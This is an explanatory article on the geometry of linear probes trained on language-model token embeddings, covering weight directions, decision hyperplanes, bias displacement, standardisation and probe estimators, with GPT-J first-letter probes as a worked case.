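# The geometry of linear probes on token embeddings: direction, hyperplane, bias and cosine similarity

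## Token embeddings and the linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what those vectors encode. It multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, sums the products, and adds a learned bias. The sign of the total determines whether the output is yes or no. A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector, and a probe can test whether the vector for a word encodes, for example, the word's first letter.

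A trained probe's arithmetic is simple enough to describe geometrically. Its weights give a direction in the space of vectors, and a flat boundary separates the cases it accepts from the cases it rejects. Whether that direction can also be treated as the place where the model stores the property depends on what the vectors are and what the probe computes.

### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The cuts can look arbitrary. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives an example from the tokenizer of the GPT models. The word "dictionary" is a single token with a space in front but splits into "d" and "ictionary"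 without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary".

The model then looks up each number in a table with one row per token. Each row is a list of learned numbers called the token embedding. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters released in 2021, has 50,257 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, so its table holds about 206 million numbers. (The model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 50,400 rows, but the tokenizer doesn't use 143 of them.) The values start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the next token. No step in this procedure explicitly gives the model a token's spelling.

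A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. In GPT-J, "bank" starts as the same 4,096 numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The model's 28 layers then modify this vector using the preceding tokens, so the vector at any later layer, called an activation, depends on the context. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes for spelling on 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with each word placed in a neutral sentence unrelated to its spelling. They counted only accuracy beyond what the word's length and its unordered set of letters would allow. Roughly 70% of the letter signal at the word was already in the token embedding. For the first letter, the share was 53 to 56%, and intermediate layers added the rest.

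The model has a second table at its output, called the output or unembedding matrix. It turns the last activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token the model predicts next. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) explains that the input table has to supply vectors that later layers can work with, whereas the output matrix has to distinguish between candidate tokens. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate matrices. GPT-J appears to as well, judging by the configuration listed for it in ModelCenter, a third-party software library. A probe on GPT-J's token embeddings therefore examines only the input table.

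### Dot products, angles and hyperplanes

A vector of two numbers, such as (3, 4), can be drawn on paper as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. The definitions below apply unchanged to vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the products:

(3, 4) · (2, 1) = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10.

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. So (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24. The angle θ between two vectors a and b links these quantities:

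a · b = |a| |b| cos θ,

where |a| is the length of a. Dividing the dot product by both lengths leaves cos θ, the cosine similarity. For the two vectors above it is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are orthogonal, since −12 + 12 = 0. Length plays no part: replacing (2, 1) with (4, 2) doubles the dot product and leaves the cosine similarity at 0.89.

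Lopardo and colleagues compared the input and output embedding tables in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo that keeps them separate. The input and output vectors of the same token had a mean cosine similarity of 0.012, so they were nearly orthogonal. After the researchers fitted the best linear map from one table to the other, the mean similarity rose to 0.574. The tables evidently hold related information but arrange it differently, so a direction that a probe finds in one need not mean anything in the other.

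A hyperplane is the set of all points whose dot product with a fixed vector has a fixed value. In two dimensions it is a line. With the vector (3, 4), the points where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 form a line through the origin, and the points where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12 form a parallel line that does not pass through the origin. In three dimensions it is a plane. With the vector (0, 0, 1), the value 0 gives the floor of a room with the origin in one corner, and the value 2 gives a ceiling two units up. In GPT-J's embedding space a hyperplane has 4,095 dimensions, and it still divides the space in two.

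### What a linear probe tests

A linear probe computes the score w · x + b for an embedding x. The weight vector w has as many numbers as x, and the bias b is a single number. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. With w = (3, 4) and b = −12, the point (2, 2) scores 14 − 12 = 2, a yes, and (2, 1) scores 10 − 12 = −2, a no. The points that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which here is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the model. A probe on GPT-J's embeddings has 4,097 learned parameters, made up of 4,096 weights and the bias.

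*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers that take readings at many points without disturbing anything. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

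That fall comes from a change in the form of the information, since no layer can add information about a picture that the pixels did not already contain. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of computer code that contains the same image. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person in the lion's path could not use it in time. A classifier is limited to one weighted sum mainly because it then measures how usable the information is in this sense.

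The case for a simple probe is even stronger with token embeddings. Practically every token has its own row, so a classifier with enough capacity could memorise which row belongs to which token and then answer any question about spelling. In this trivial sense, the information is present even if the rows are random. On a large vocabulary, it is much harder to succeed with a single weighted sum, because the tokens that begin with K, for example, must lie on one side of a flat boundary and nearly all other tokens on the other.

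A linear probe can miss a property that the embeddings encode. Suppose a property holds at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and fails at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the two groups, but a slightly more flexible classifier could. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

### Letters in the embeddings of GPT-J

Spelling is a good test case because the right answers are unambiguous and the model never receives them directly. For each of the 26 letters, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a classifier to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. The classifiers were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries, and each had about 34 million trainable parameters for GPT-J. They balanced the data so that half the tokens contained the letter, held out about a fifth of the tokens for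 testing, and kept forms of the same word, such as singular and plural, on the same side of the split.

They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier identifies), on a scale to 100. GPT-J had the highest average of the models they compared, 93.70, against 84.25 for the much smaller GPT-2. As a control, the same kind of classifier on random vectors scored 48.36, about what guessing achieves. Memorising rows does not help with tokens absent from training, so GPT-J's embeddings must have some regular relation to spelling.

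Kaushal and Mahowald offer two partial explanations for how embeddings come to encode spelling. The first is that some letters correlate with grammatical category. For example, about 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. A classifier given only grammatical categories, which a tagger had derived from GPT-J's embeddings, scored 61.24 at predicting letters, well above chance but far below a classifier given the full embeddings. The second is that the tokenizer splits the same long word in many different ways across the training text, over 200 by their estimate if inflected forms and misspellings are included. A model that learned spelling could relate these versions to one another. When they trained simple word vectors on text with a few more random splits, the letter scores rose from 63.23 to 66.00. This is a small gain on a toy model, but it was consistent across repeated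 runs.

Watkins and Bloom (2023), in a post on the web forum LessWrong, trained linear probes, which Kaushal and Mahowald did not report trying. They took GPT-J's embedding table and kept the 46,893 tokens that consist entirely of English letters, apart from a possible leading space. On these they trained 26 letter-presence probes, one per letter, to predict whether a token contains that letter. With hardly any tuning, the probes got F1 scores close to those of the MLPs. Watkins and Bloom then wanted to compare the probes with GPT-J's own answers, but the model tended to answer yes whenever a prompt asked for a one-token yes or no about a letter in a word. It was good at naming a word's first letter, so they trained 26 first-letter probes, each of which separates the tokens that begin with a given letter from all the rest. These scored higher than the letter-presence probes, and the study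 uses their directions in its later work on cosine similarity and altered embeddings.

The study's results warrant some caution because GPT-J is an old model and the post was not peer-reviewed. Watkins and Bloom also computed their F1 scores on the whole set of tokens, including the training examples, and they say that overfitting is possible. Their linear probes beat the MLPs on J, Q, X and Z, the rarest letters, which is one sign of overfitting. An MLP can imitate any linear probe, so it should do at least as well in a fair test.

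Results for newer models are mixed. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained non-linear probes on the embeddings of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with seven to eight billion parameters. The probes identified the first letter of unseen tokens correctly more than 80% of the time and did worse with each later letter. Hiraoka and Inui report in a footnote, without figures, that a linear classifier could not extract the letters at all. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Acharya and colleagues, whose linear probes recovered letters from the embeddings of held-out words in a set of models that includes later members of the same three families. The failure probably came from how Hiraoka and Inui set up their linear classifier. The two studies agree on the main point, that the embedding holds part of a word's spelling and later layers supply more.

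### The shape of the embedding cloud

Watkins and Bloom also measured where GPT-J's embeddings lie. Their centroid, the mean of all 50,257 vectors, is 1.7158 from the origin. The tokens are on average 1.0028 from the centroid. Most are between 0.9 and 1.1 from it, the closest is 0.0617 away, and the farthest is 1.3086 away. A follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void*, adds that the embeddings have lengths of about 2, all between 1.74 and 2.24.

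These figures are consistent. For any set of points, the mean squared length equals the squared length of the centroid plus the mean squared distance from the centroid. Here that sum is about 1.7158² + 1.0028² = 3.95, which gives a root-mean-square length of 1.99.

The token embeddings therefore lie well to one side of the origin and share a large component. The average dot product of two random tokens is the squared length of the centroid, 1.7158², or about 2.94. This implies a cosine similarity of roughly 2.94 / 3.95, or 0.74, so even unrelated words are typically about 42 degrees apart. Whatever distinguishes them, including spelling, must be in the smaller part that remains after subtracting the centroid.

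The narrow band of distances is not very surprising, because a squared distance in this space is a sum of 4,096 terms, and random variations among so many terms largely cancel out. Readers of *Mapping the semantic void* pointed out that vectors drawn from a normal distribution would form a thin shell around any reference point, and the post now includes a note about this.

About 1,000 tokens lie closer to the centroid than the main band, and many of the closest are strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which hardly ever occurred in the training text. That token consists only of letters, so it is one of the 46,893 tokens that the probes had to classify. Its embedding lies only 0.06 from the centroid, compared with about 1 for an ordinary word, so it provides very little signal for a probe for the letter S.

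## What the weights and the bias define: a direction, a hyperplane and a distance

A linear probe depends on an embedding x only through the score w · x + b, so we can use simple algebra to work out what the weights and the bias each do. For example, a probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 has the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 as its decision boundary.

### The weight vector and the boundary

Let p and q be any two points on the decision boundary. Both score zero, so w · p + b = 0 and w · q + b = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the bias and leaves

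w · (p − q) = 0.

The vector p − q runs along the boundary from q to p, and w is at right angles to it. Since p and q could be any two boundary points, w is at right angles to every line within the boundary. In the example, (2, 1) and (−2, 4) are both on the boundary, because 6 + 4 = 10 and −6 + 16 = 10. Their difference is (4, −3), and its dot product with w is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0. This proof is standard and works in any number of dimensions. It appears, for instance, in *Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*.

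The weights alone therefore determine the tilt of the boundary. If the bias is zero, the boundary is the hyperplane w · x = 0, known as the orthogonal complement of w. It passes through the origin and consists of every vector at right angles to w. In GPT-J it has 4,095 dimensions, because the equation places one constraint on 4,096 coordinates.

Chugg and Jenkins (2023), in *Hyperplane Geometry in Machine Learning*, add the converse, that the only vectors at right angles to the whole of this hyperplane are multiples of w. The hyperplane therefore determines the direction of w except for its sign, since w and −w have the same orthogonal complement. Reversing the direction swaps the yes and no sides.

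A bias other than zero gives a parallel copy of this hyperplane. Suppose p is on the boundary and v is any vector in the orthogonal complement. Then

w · (p + v) + b = (w · p + b) + w · v = 0 + 0,

so p + v is on the boundary too. The subtraction above shows that every boundary point has this form. The boundary is the orthogonal complement with p added to each of its vectors.

The orthogonal complement of w and the decision boundary are easy to confuse, but they behave differently. Adding two vectors in the orthogonal complement gives another vector in it, but adding the boundary points (2, 1) and (−2, 4) gives (0, 5), which scores 10 and is well inside the yes region. If a researcher removes the part of an embedding that lies along w, the result is in the orthogonal complement and scores b, so it is on the decision boundary only if b is zero.

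### Position along w and distance from the boundary

Dividing w by its length gives a vector u = w/|w| that points the same way and has length 1. For w = (3, 4) the length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Any embedding splits into a part along u and a part in the orthogonal complement:

x = (x · u) u + x⊥.

The number x · u is the position of x along w. It measures how far to travel from the origin in the direction of w to draw level with x, and it is negative if x lies behind the origin. The other part, x⊥, is at right angles to w and adds nothing to the dot product. The score is therefore

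w · x + b = |w| (x · u) + b.

Setting the score to zero gives x · u = −b/|w|, so every point on the boundary has this position along w. The boundary point nearest the origin is (−b/|w|) u, which has no component perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, any such component would add length. In the example, −b/|w| = 10/5 = 2, so the boundary is 2 units from the origin and its nearest point is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This point lies on the boundary because 3×1.2 + 4×1.6 = 10. The probe with the same weights and a bias of −12 has a parallel boundary slightly farther out, at 12/5 = 2.4.

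The distance from the boundary to any point x is the difference between their positions along w:

r = x · u − (−b/|w|) = (w · x + b)/|w|.

So the signed distance is the score divided by the length of w, positive on the yes side and negative on the no side. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 derive the same formula in the other direction. They start at x, move back a distance r along u, and set the score there to zero. For (4, 2), whose distance is 2, this gives the point (4, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.4), where the score is zero because 3×2.8 + 4×0.4 = 10.

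| Point | w · x | Score | Position along w | Signed distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | −3 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The probe classifies (1, 1) as a no, even though it makes a smaller angle with w than (4, 2) does, because its vector is too short to reach the boundary. The origin's signed distance from the boundary is b/|w|, here −2, which is easy to mix up with the boundary's position measured from the origin, −b/|w|, here +2.

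### How far the bias moves the boundary

Watkins and Bloom describe the hyperplane perpendicular to w and write that the role of the bias is "to displace it b units in the w direction". The correct displacement is −b/|w| units, so their version reverses the sign and leaves out the length of w.

The sign error is the more confusing of the two. When the bias is negative, w · x must exceed |b| before the score turns positive, so the boundary moves forward along w, towards embeddings with a larger dot product. In the example, the post's rule would move the hyperplane 10 units backwards, through the point (−6, −8). That point scores −18 − 32 − 10 = −60, far from the score of 0 that defines the boundary.

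The error may come from mixing two ways of writing a hyperplane. Chugg and Jenkins write it as a · x = c, where c is the negative of the bias. Bishop notes that this negated bias is sometimes called a threshold. If the vector a has length 1, the hyperplane lies c units along it. The post's sentence would be right under that convention, but the post's probes add the bias and have long weight vectors.

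In GPT-J the difference is large. Watkins and Bloom report that all 26 first-letter probes have negative biases, but they do not list the values. They give a figure of 121.05 that appears to be the average length of the weight vectors, and 86.95 for the letter X, one of the shortest. If a probe for the letter S had a weight vector of length 121 and a bias of −2.3, its boundary would lie 2.3/121 = 0.019 units from the origin, in the direction of w. The post's rule would put it 2.3 units away in the opposite direction. The example uses −2.3 because a probe would have this bias if the embeddings carried no information about whether a token begins with S. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the 4,266 tokens that begin with S and the 42,627 that do not.

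No GPT-J embedding is longer than about 2.24, so all of them would lie on the same side of a hyperplane 2.3 units from the origin. Under the post's rule, this probe would classify every token as positive. Correcting the sign but not the length would make it classify every token as negative.

The cloud of embeddings has a radius of about 1 but is much narrower along any single direction. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their positions along a given direction would have a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. An offset of 0.019 could then change the probe's answer for a large share of the tokens.

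The raw value of a bias means little without the length of w, as a larger example shows. *Geometry and Linear Algebraic Operations*, an appendix to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, contains a hand-built classifier that tells small pictures of trousers from pictures of t-shirts. It labels a picture "trousers" when w · x is above −1,500,000, a threshold chosen by eye that amounts to a bias of +1,500,000, and it is right about 79% of the time. The pictures have 784 pixels with values of at most 256, so no picture can be more than 28 × 256 = 7,168 units from the origin. If the bias were itself the boundary's distance from the origin, the boundary would be about 200 times as far away as the farthest possible picture.

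The slip in the GPT-J post does not affect its results, most of which depend only on the directions of the weight vectors. Where the bias does matter, Watkins and Bloom work from the formula, noting that an embedding with its component along w removed scores b. Because b is negative, the probe classifies that embedding as negative.

### Rescaling the weights and the bias together

Doubling both w and b doubles every score but doesn't change its sign. The boundary doesn't move, since 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 20 describes the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. The distances also stay the same, because the score and the length of w both double. Multiplying by any positive factor preserves the signs, the boundary and the distances, while a negative factor keeps the boundary but swaps yes and no.

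What changes is the probe's confidence, if it has one. Researchers often train linear probes by logistic regression, which converts a score s into a probability of yes:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the score increases and 0 as it decreases. The three probes below have the same boundary and classify every point the same way, but they assign very different probabilities.

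| w | b | Score of (1, 1) | Probability of yes | Score of (4, 2) | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | −2 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 4) | −10 | −3 | 0.047 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| (6, 8) | −20 | −6 | 0.0025 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

In the first row, w has length 1, so the scores are distances. The CS229 notes suggest this normalisation because otherwise scaling up w and b can make the score on a correctly classified training example arbitrarily large without meaningfully changing what the classifier does.

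The weights and the bias need to be scaled together. Shortening w to (0.6, 0.8) to compare directions, but keeping the old bias of −10, moves the boundary from 2 units from the origin to 10.

The length of w thus measures how steeply the score rises along w. Moving an embedding 1/|w| units along w raises the score by 1, which multiplies the odds of yes by e, about 2.7. For a first-letter probe whose weight vector has length 121, that step is 0.008. The weight vectors of the letter-presence probes are between 65.9 and 80.6 long, so their steps are 0.012 to 0.015.

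Watkins and Bloom noticed that even the shortest first-letter vector is longer than the longest letter-presence vector. They suggest that first letters may matter more for distinguishing the meanings or uses of words. The geometry supports only a narrower conclusion, that the first-letter probes change from a confident negative prediction to a confident positive one over a shorter distance. This could be because first letters are easier to separate, but a vector's length also depends on how long training ran and whether it penalised large weights.

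### Standardised and centred embeddings

Researchers often standardise their data before they train a probe. They subtract the mean μᵢ from each coordinate and divide by its standard deviation σᵢ, so that a coordinate with large values does not dominate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

A probe trained on these values has weights v and a bias c that apply to z. To use it on ordinary embeddings, substitute the definition of z into the score v · z + c and collect the terms that contain x. The result is a probe on x with

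wᵢ = vᵢ/σᵢ and b = c − w · μ.

For example, suppose the two coordinates have means (1, 2) and standard deviations (2, 0.5), and the trained probe has v = (6, 2) and c = 1. Then w = (6/2, 2/0.5) = (3, 4) and b = 1 − (3×1 + 4×2) = −10, the same probe as before. The point (4, 2) becomes (1.5, 0) after standardising and scores 6×1.5 + 1 = 10, the same score that w and b give. In *Inverse transform of coefficients of a linear model* (2019), the GitHub user sebp provides a short Python class for this conversion, which needs only the means and standard deviations from training.

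Every token's score stays the same, but the directions of v = (6, 2) and w = (3, 4) differ by about 35 degrees. Anyone who takes v directly from the training software and compares it with raw embeddings is using the wrong vector.

Distances also depend on the coordinates. The point (4, 2) is 2 units from the boundary in the raw space and 10/√40, or about 1.6, in the standardised one. The shortest route to the boundary also differs. In the standardised space it runs along v, which corresponds to the raw direction (12, 1), because converting a step back to raw coordinates multiplies each component by that coordinate's standard deviation. A direction can therefore be at right angles to the boundary in one space but not in the other.

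A discussion of logistic regression in Thinklab's *Rephetio*, an open research project on new uses for existing drugs, describes standardisation as transforming the coefficients, not the model. This is true of a probe already fitted. Training on standardised inputs can produce a different probe if the method penalises large weights, because the penalty then applies to v instead of w.

Centring is the simpler operation of subtracting the mean without dividing by anything. Since x = (x − μ) + μ,

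w · x + b = w · (x − μ) + (b + w · μ).

Moving the origin to the centroid μ leaves the weights the same and changes the bias to b + w · μ. The boundary still passes between the same tokens at the same distances. With μ = (1, 2), the example's bias changes from −10 to −10 + 11 = 1, so the origin is now on the yes side of the boundary instead of the no side.

The bias is always the score at the origin. *Interpretation of the logistic regression coefficients*, a section of an online textbook, equivalently describes the intercept in logistic regression as the log-odds when every predictor is zero. No token in GPT-J's raw embedding space is near the origin. After centring, the bias is the score at the centroid of the embeddings, which is close to some real tokens.

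The difference can be large because GPT-J's centroid is 1.7158 units from the origin. For a weight vector of length 121, w · μ could be anything from −208 to 208, depending on the angle between w and μ. Even at 89 degrees, w · μ would be about 3.6, and centring would change a bias of −2.3 to +1.3. The sign of a bias learned on uncentred embeddings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing w · μ.

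### One position on one line

A probe on GPT-J's embeddings has 4,096 weights, but its output depends on only one number from each embedding, the position x · u along a single line. The weights determine the line, and the bias and the length of w together determine the point on it where the probe's answer changes from no to yes. Moving an embedding in any of the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to the line doesn't change the output.

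In the small example, the points (4, 2), (0, 5) and (100, −70) all score 10, so embeddings with similar high scores are not necessarily close to each other. The embeddings of two random GPT-J tokens are about 1.4 units apart. If the cloud of embeddings were equally wide in every direction, their positions along a given line would typically differ by only about 0.02.

Bishop's chapter presents this reduction to one dimension as a way of understanding linear classifiers in general. According to the chapter, the projection usually loses much of the information, and classes that are far apart in the full space can overlap heavily on a badly chosen line. A successful probe shows that the two classes mostly separate on at least one line, but it doesn't show how else their embeddings differ.

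The 26 first-letter probes depend on an embedding's position along 26 lines, which leaves at least 4,070 dimensions that affect none of them. Their results can also conflict. Bishop's chapter shows that when each classifier separates one class from all the rest, some regions of the space fall on the positive side of more than one classifier, and others fall on the positive side of none. The origin of GPT-J's embedding space is in a region of the second kind, since all 26 biases are negative.

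Choosing the letter whose probe gives the highest score removes the conflict, but it also creates new boundaries. The boundary between P and S is then the set of points where the two scores are equal:

(w_P − w_S) · x + (b_P − b_S) = 0.

If the predicted letter is the one whose probe gives the highest score, the boundary between P and S is at right angles to the difference between their weight vectors, and in general to neither vector on its own. Watkins and Bloom instead predict the first letter by choosing the probe whose weight vector has the highest cosine similarity with the token embedding, which ignores the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors. Under their rule, the boundary passes through the origin at right angles to u_P − u_S, where u_P and u_S are the weight vectors scaled to length 1.

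## Fitting the direction

Several methods can compute a linear probe's weights from labelled embeddings. On the same data, they can give directions that differ by 40 degrees or more but classify about equally well. The choice of method therefore matters most when a researcher wants to interpret the direction as well as use the classifier.

### Four estimators

Four methods of fitting the direction, called estimators, are common in work on language models. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean embeddings of the positive and negative classes, y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and s is the probe's score.

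| Estimator | Weight vector | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | μ₊ − μ₋ | The gap between the class means along a direction of length 1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | The same gap, divided by the spread within the classes |
| Logistic regression | The w that minimises the average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), usually with a penalty on its length | The probability given to the correct labels |
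| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | The shortest w for which ys is at least 1 for every example | The distance from the boundary to the nearest example |

The mean difference needs no training. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth* to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the activations of Llama 2 models. They call the method mass-mean probing.

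Linear discriminant analysis corrects the mean difference with Σ, the within-class covariance matrix. Each entry of Σ is the product of two coordinates, averaged over all embeddings after subtracting each embedding's class mean. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together.

In an SVM, the examples nearest the boundary score exactly +1 or −1, so by the distance rule for hyperplanes they lie 1/|w| from it. This distance is called the margin, and the SVM makes it as large as possible by choosing the shortest w. If no hyperplane separates the classes, the usual SVM instead minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), plus a penalty on the length of w.

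The estimators use different parts of the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference depends only on the two class means, whereas logistic regression optimises its direction over every training example. The SVM's direction depends only on the examples at the margin or on the wrong side of it.

Some of these methods give the same direction under certain conditions. If the embeddings vary equally in every direction within each class, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and linear discriminant analysis gives the mean-difference direction. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ, the true log-odds of the positive class are a linear function of x with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so logistic regression approaches the discriminant direction as the number of examples grows. Logistic regression also approaches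 the SVM's direction when a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly and the penalty is close to zero.

### Why tilting away from the mean difference helps

Suppose the class means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so that the mean difference is (1, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it is useless on its own. It is still informative about the first coordinate, because the two have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The inverse matrix is

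Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]],

and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The cosine similarity between this direction and the mean difference is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees.

With w = (1, 0), the mean scores of the classes are 1 apart and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are normally distributed and the boundary is halfway between them, each class mean is half a standard deviation from the boundary, and the probe classifies about 69% of each class correctly. With w = (1, −0.8), the mean scores are still 1 apart, but the variance within each class is

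1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The standard deviation falls to 0.6, which puts each mean 0.83 standard deviations from the boundary. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rises to 80%.

For example, the mean-difference probe classifies the point (−0.3, −1) as negative because its first coordinate is negative. But since the second coordinate is −1, noise has probably lowered the first by about 0.8. The discriminant probe corrects for this, which gives −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, so it classifies the point as positive.

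Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect in terms of features. They consider a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not at right angles. Variation in the unrelated feature then shifts an activation's position along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts its weight vector to reduce this interference. In the numerical example, Σ results from a feature of variance 0.8 that shifts both coordinates equally, plus independent noise of variance 0.2 in each coordinate. The feature's direction is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference and 84 degrees from the discriminant direction. Tilting the weight vector until it is 90 degrees from the feature's direction would cancel the feature completely but increase the effect of the independent noise, and accuracy would fall slightly to 79%.

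The tilt helps only while the noise keeps the same pattern. If the correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8 on new data, the discriminant probe's accuracy would fall to 62%, while the mean-difference probe's would stay at 69%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction when they test a probe on the kind of data it was trained on, and use the plain mean difference otherwise. The more accurate of the two vectors is not necessarily the one that better matches how a model stores a feature.

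### From a strong penalty to the maximum margin

Logistic regression doesn't give one fixed direction for a dataset. It usually minimises

average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where the second term is the L2 penalty and λ sets its strength. Changing λ changes the direction of w as well as its length.

At the minimum, λw equals the average of (t − p)x over the training examples, where t is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and p is the probability that the probe gives to the positive class. A very strong penalty forces w towards zero, so every example gets nearly the same probability, which is the share π of positive examples. The average then simplifies, and

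w ≈ (π(1 − π)/λ)(μ₊ − μ₋).

So a heavily penalised logistic probe points along the mean difference, provided the penalty does not apply to the bias, as in the formula above.

For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, the whole path has a simple form. The direction is always proportional to (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix and k runs from zero with no penalty to infinity with an extremely strong one. Adding k to the diagonal makes the correlations between coordinates relatively less important. In the example, the direction moves from the discriminant direction back to the mean difference:

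| k | Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 76% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.997 | 70% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |

These classes overlap, so the best w has a finite length even without a penalty. But when a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, doubling w and b raises every correct score and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite w is best.

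Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens if training simply continues. They proved that, with no penalty and a small enough step size, gradient descent gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

after t steps. Here ŵ is the SVM's weight vector, and the remainder ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that it has no effect on the direction in the limit. The length of w increases without limit while its direction approaches the one with the largest margin.

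The gradient depends less and less on examples that the probe already classifies confidently. Once scores are large, an example's influence is roughly proportional to e⁻ʸˢ, where s is its score and y is its label (±1). A positive example with a score of 10 therefore has about 1/150 the influence of one with a score of 5. As w gets longer, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the gradient, and w becomes a weighted sum of these examples, which are called support vectors in an SVM.

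Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small dataset whose support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in the positive class and their mirror images in the negative class. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), and the mean difference has the same direction. Adding a positive example at (8, 0.5) and a negative one at (−8, −0.5) would not affect the SVM, because both are far from the boundary on the correct side, but it would turn the mean difference by 31 degrees, to the direction (4, 1).

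The direction converges slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in the direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only roughly halves that error, and a researcher who stops when the loss looks negligible may have a direction that is still some way from the maximum-margin one. The theorem also has conditions that probe training often doesn't meet. On a stretched version of the small dataset, Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the maximum-margin direction even after two million passes through the data. The theorem also assumes that the probe has no bias. Adding one as an extra weight on a constant input leads to the w and b that minimise |w|² + b², whereas the usual SVM minimises only |w|².

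This result blurs the distinction that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws between geometry-oriented probes (the SVM and the mean difference) and statistical ones (logistic regression). On separable data, logistic regression can give either the SVM's direction or the mean difference, depending on the penalty. Published work should state the penalty and the stopping rule, since "logistic regression" alone doesn't identify the direction.

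### What the length of the weight vector can mean

When the classes overlap and training has converged, the length of a logistic probe's weight vector reflects how well the classes separate. If the noise within each class has variance σ² in every direction, the best weight vector is (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ², which is longer when the class means are farther apart or the noise is smaller. The length also depends on the units of the embeddings, so multiplying every embedding by 10 makes the weight vector ten times shorter. GPT-J's weight vectors are long partly because its token embeddings differ so little along any one direction.

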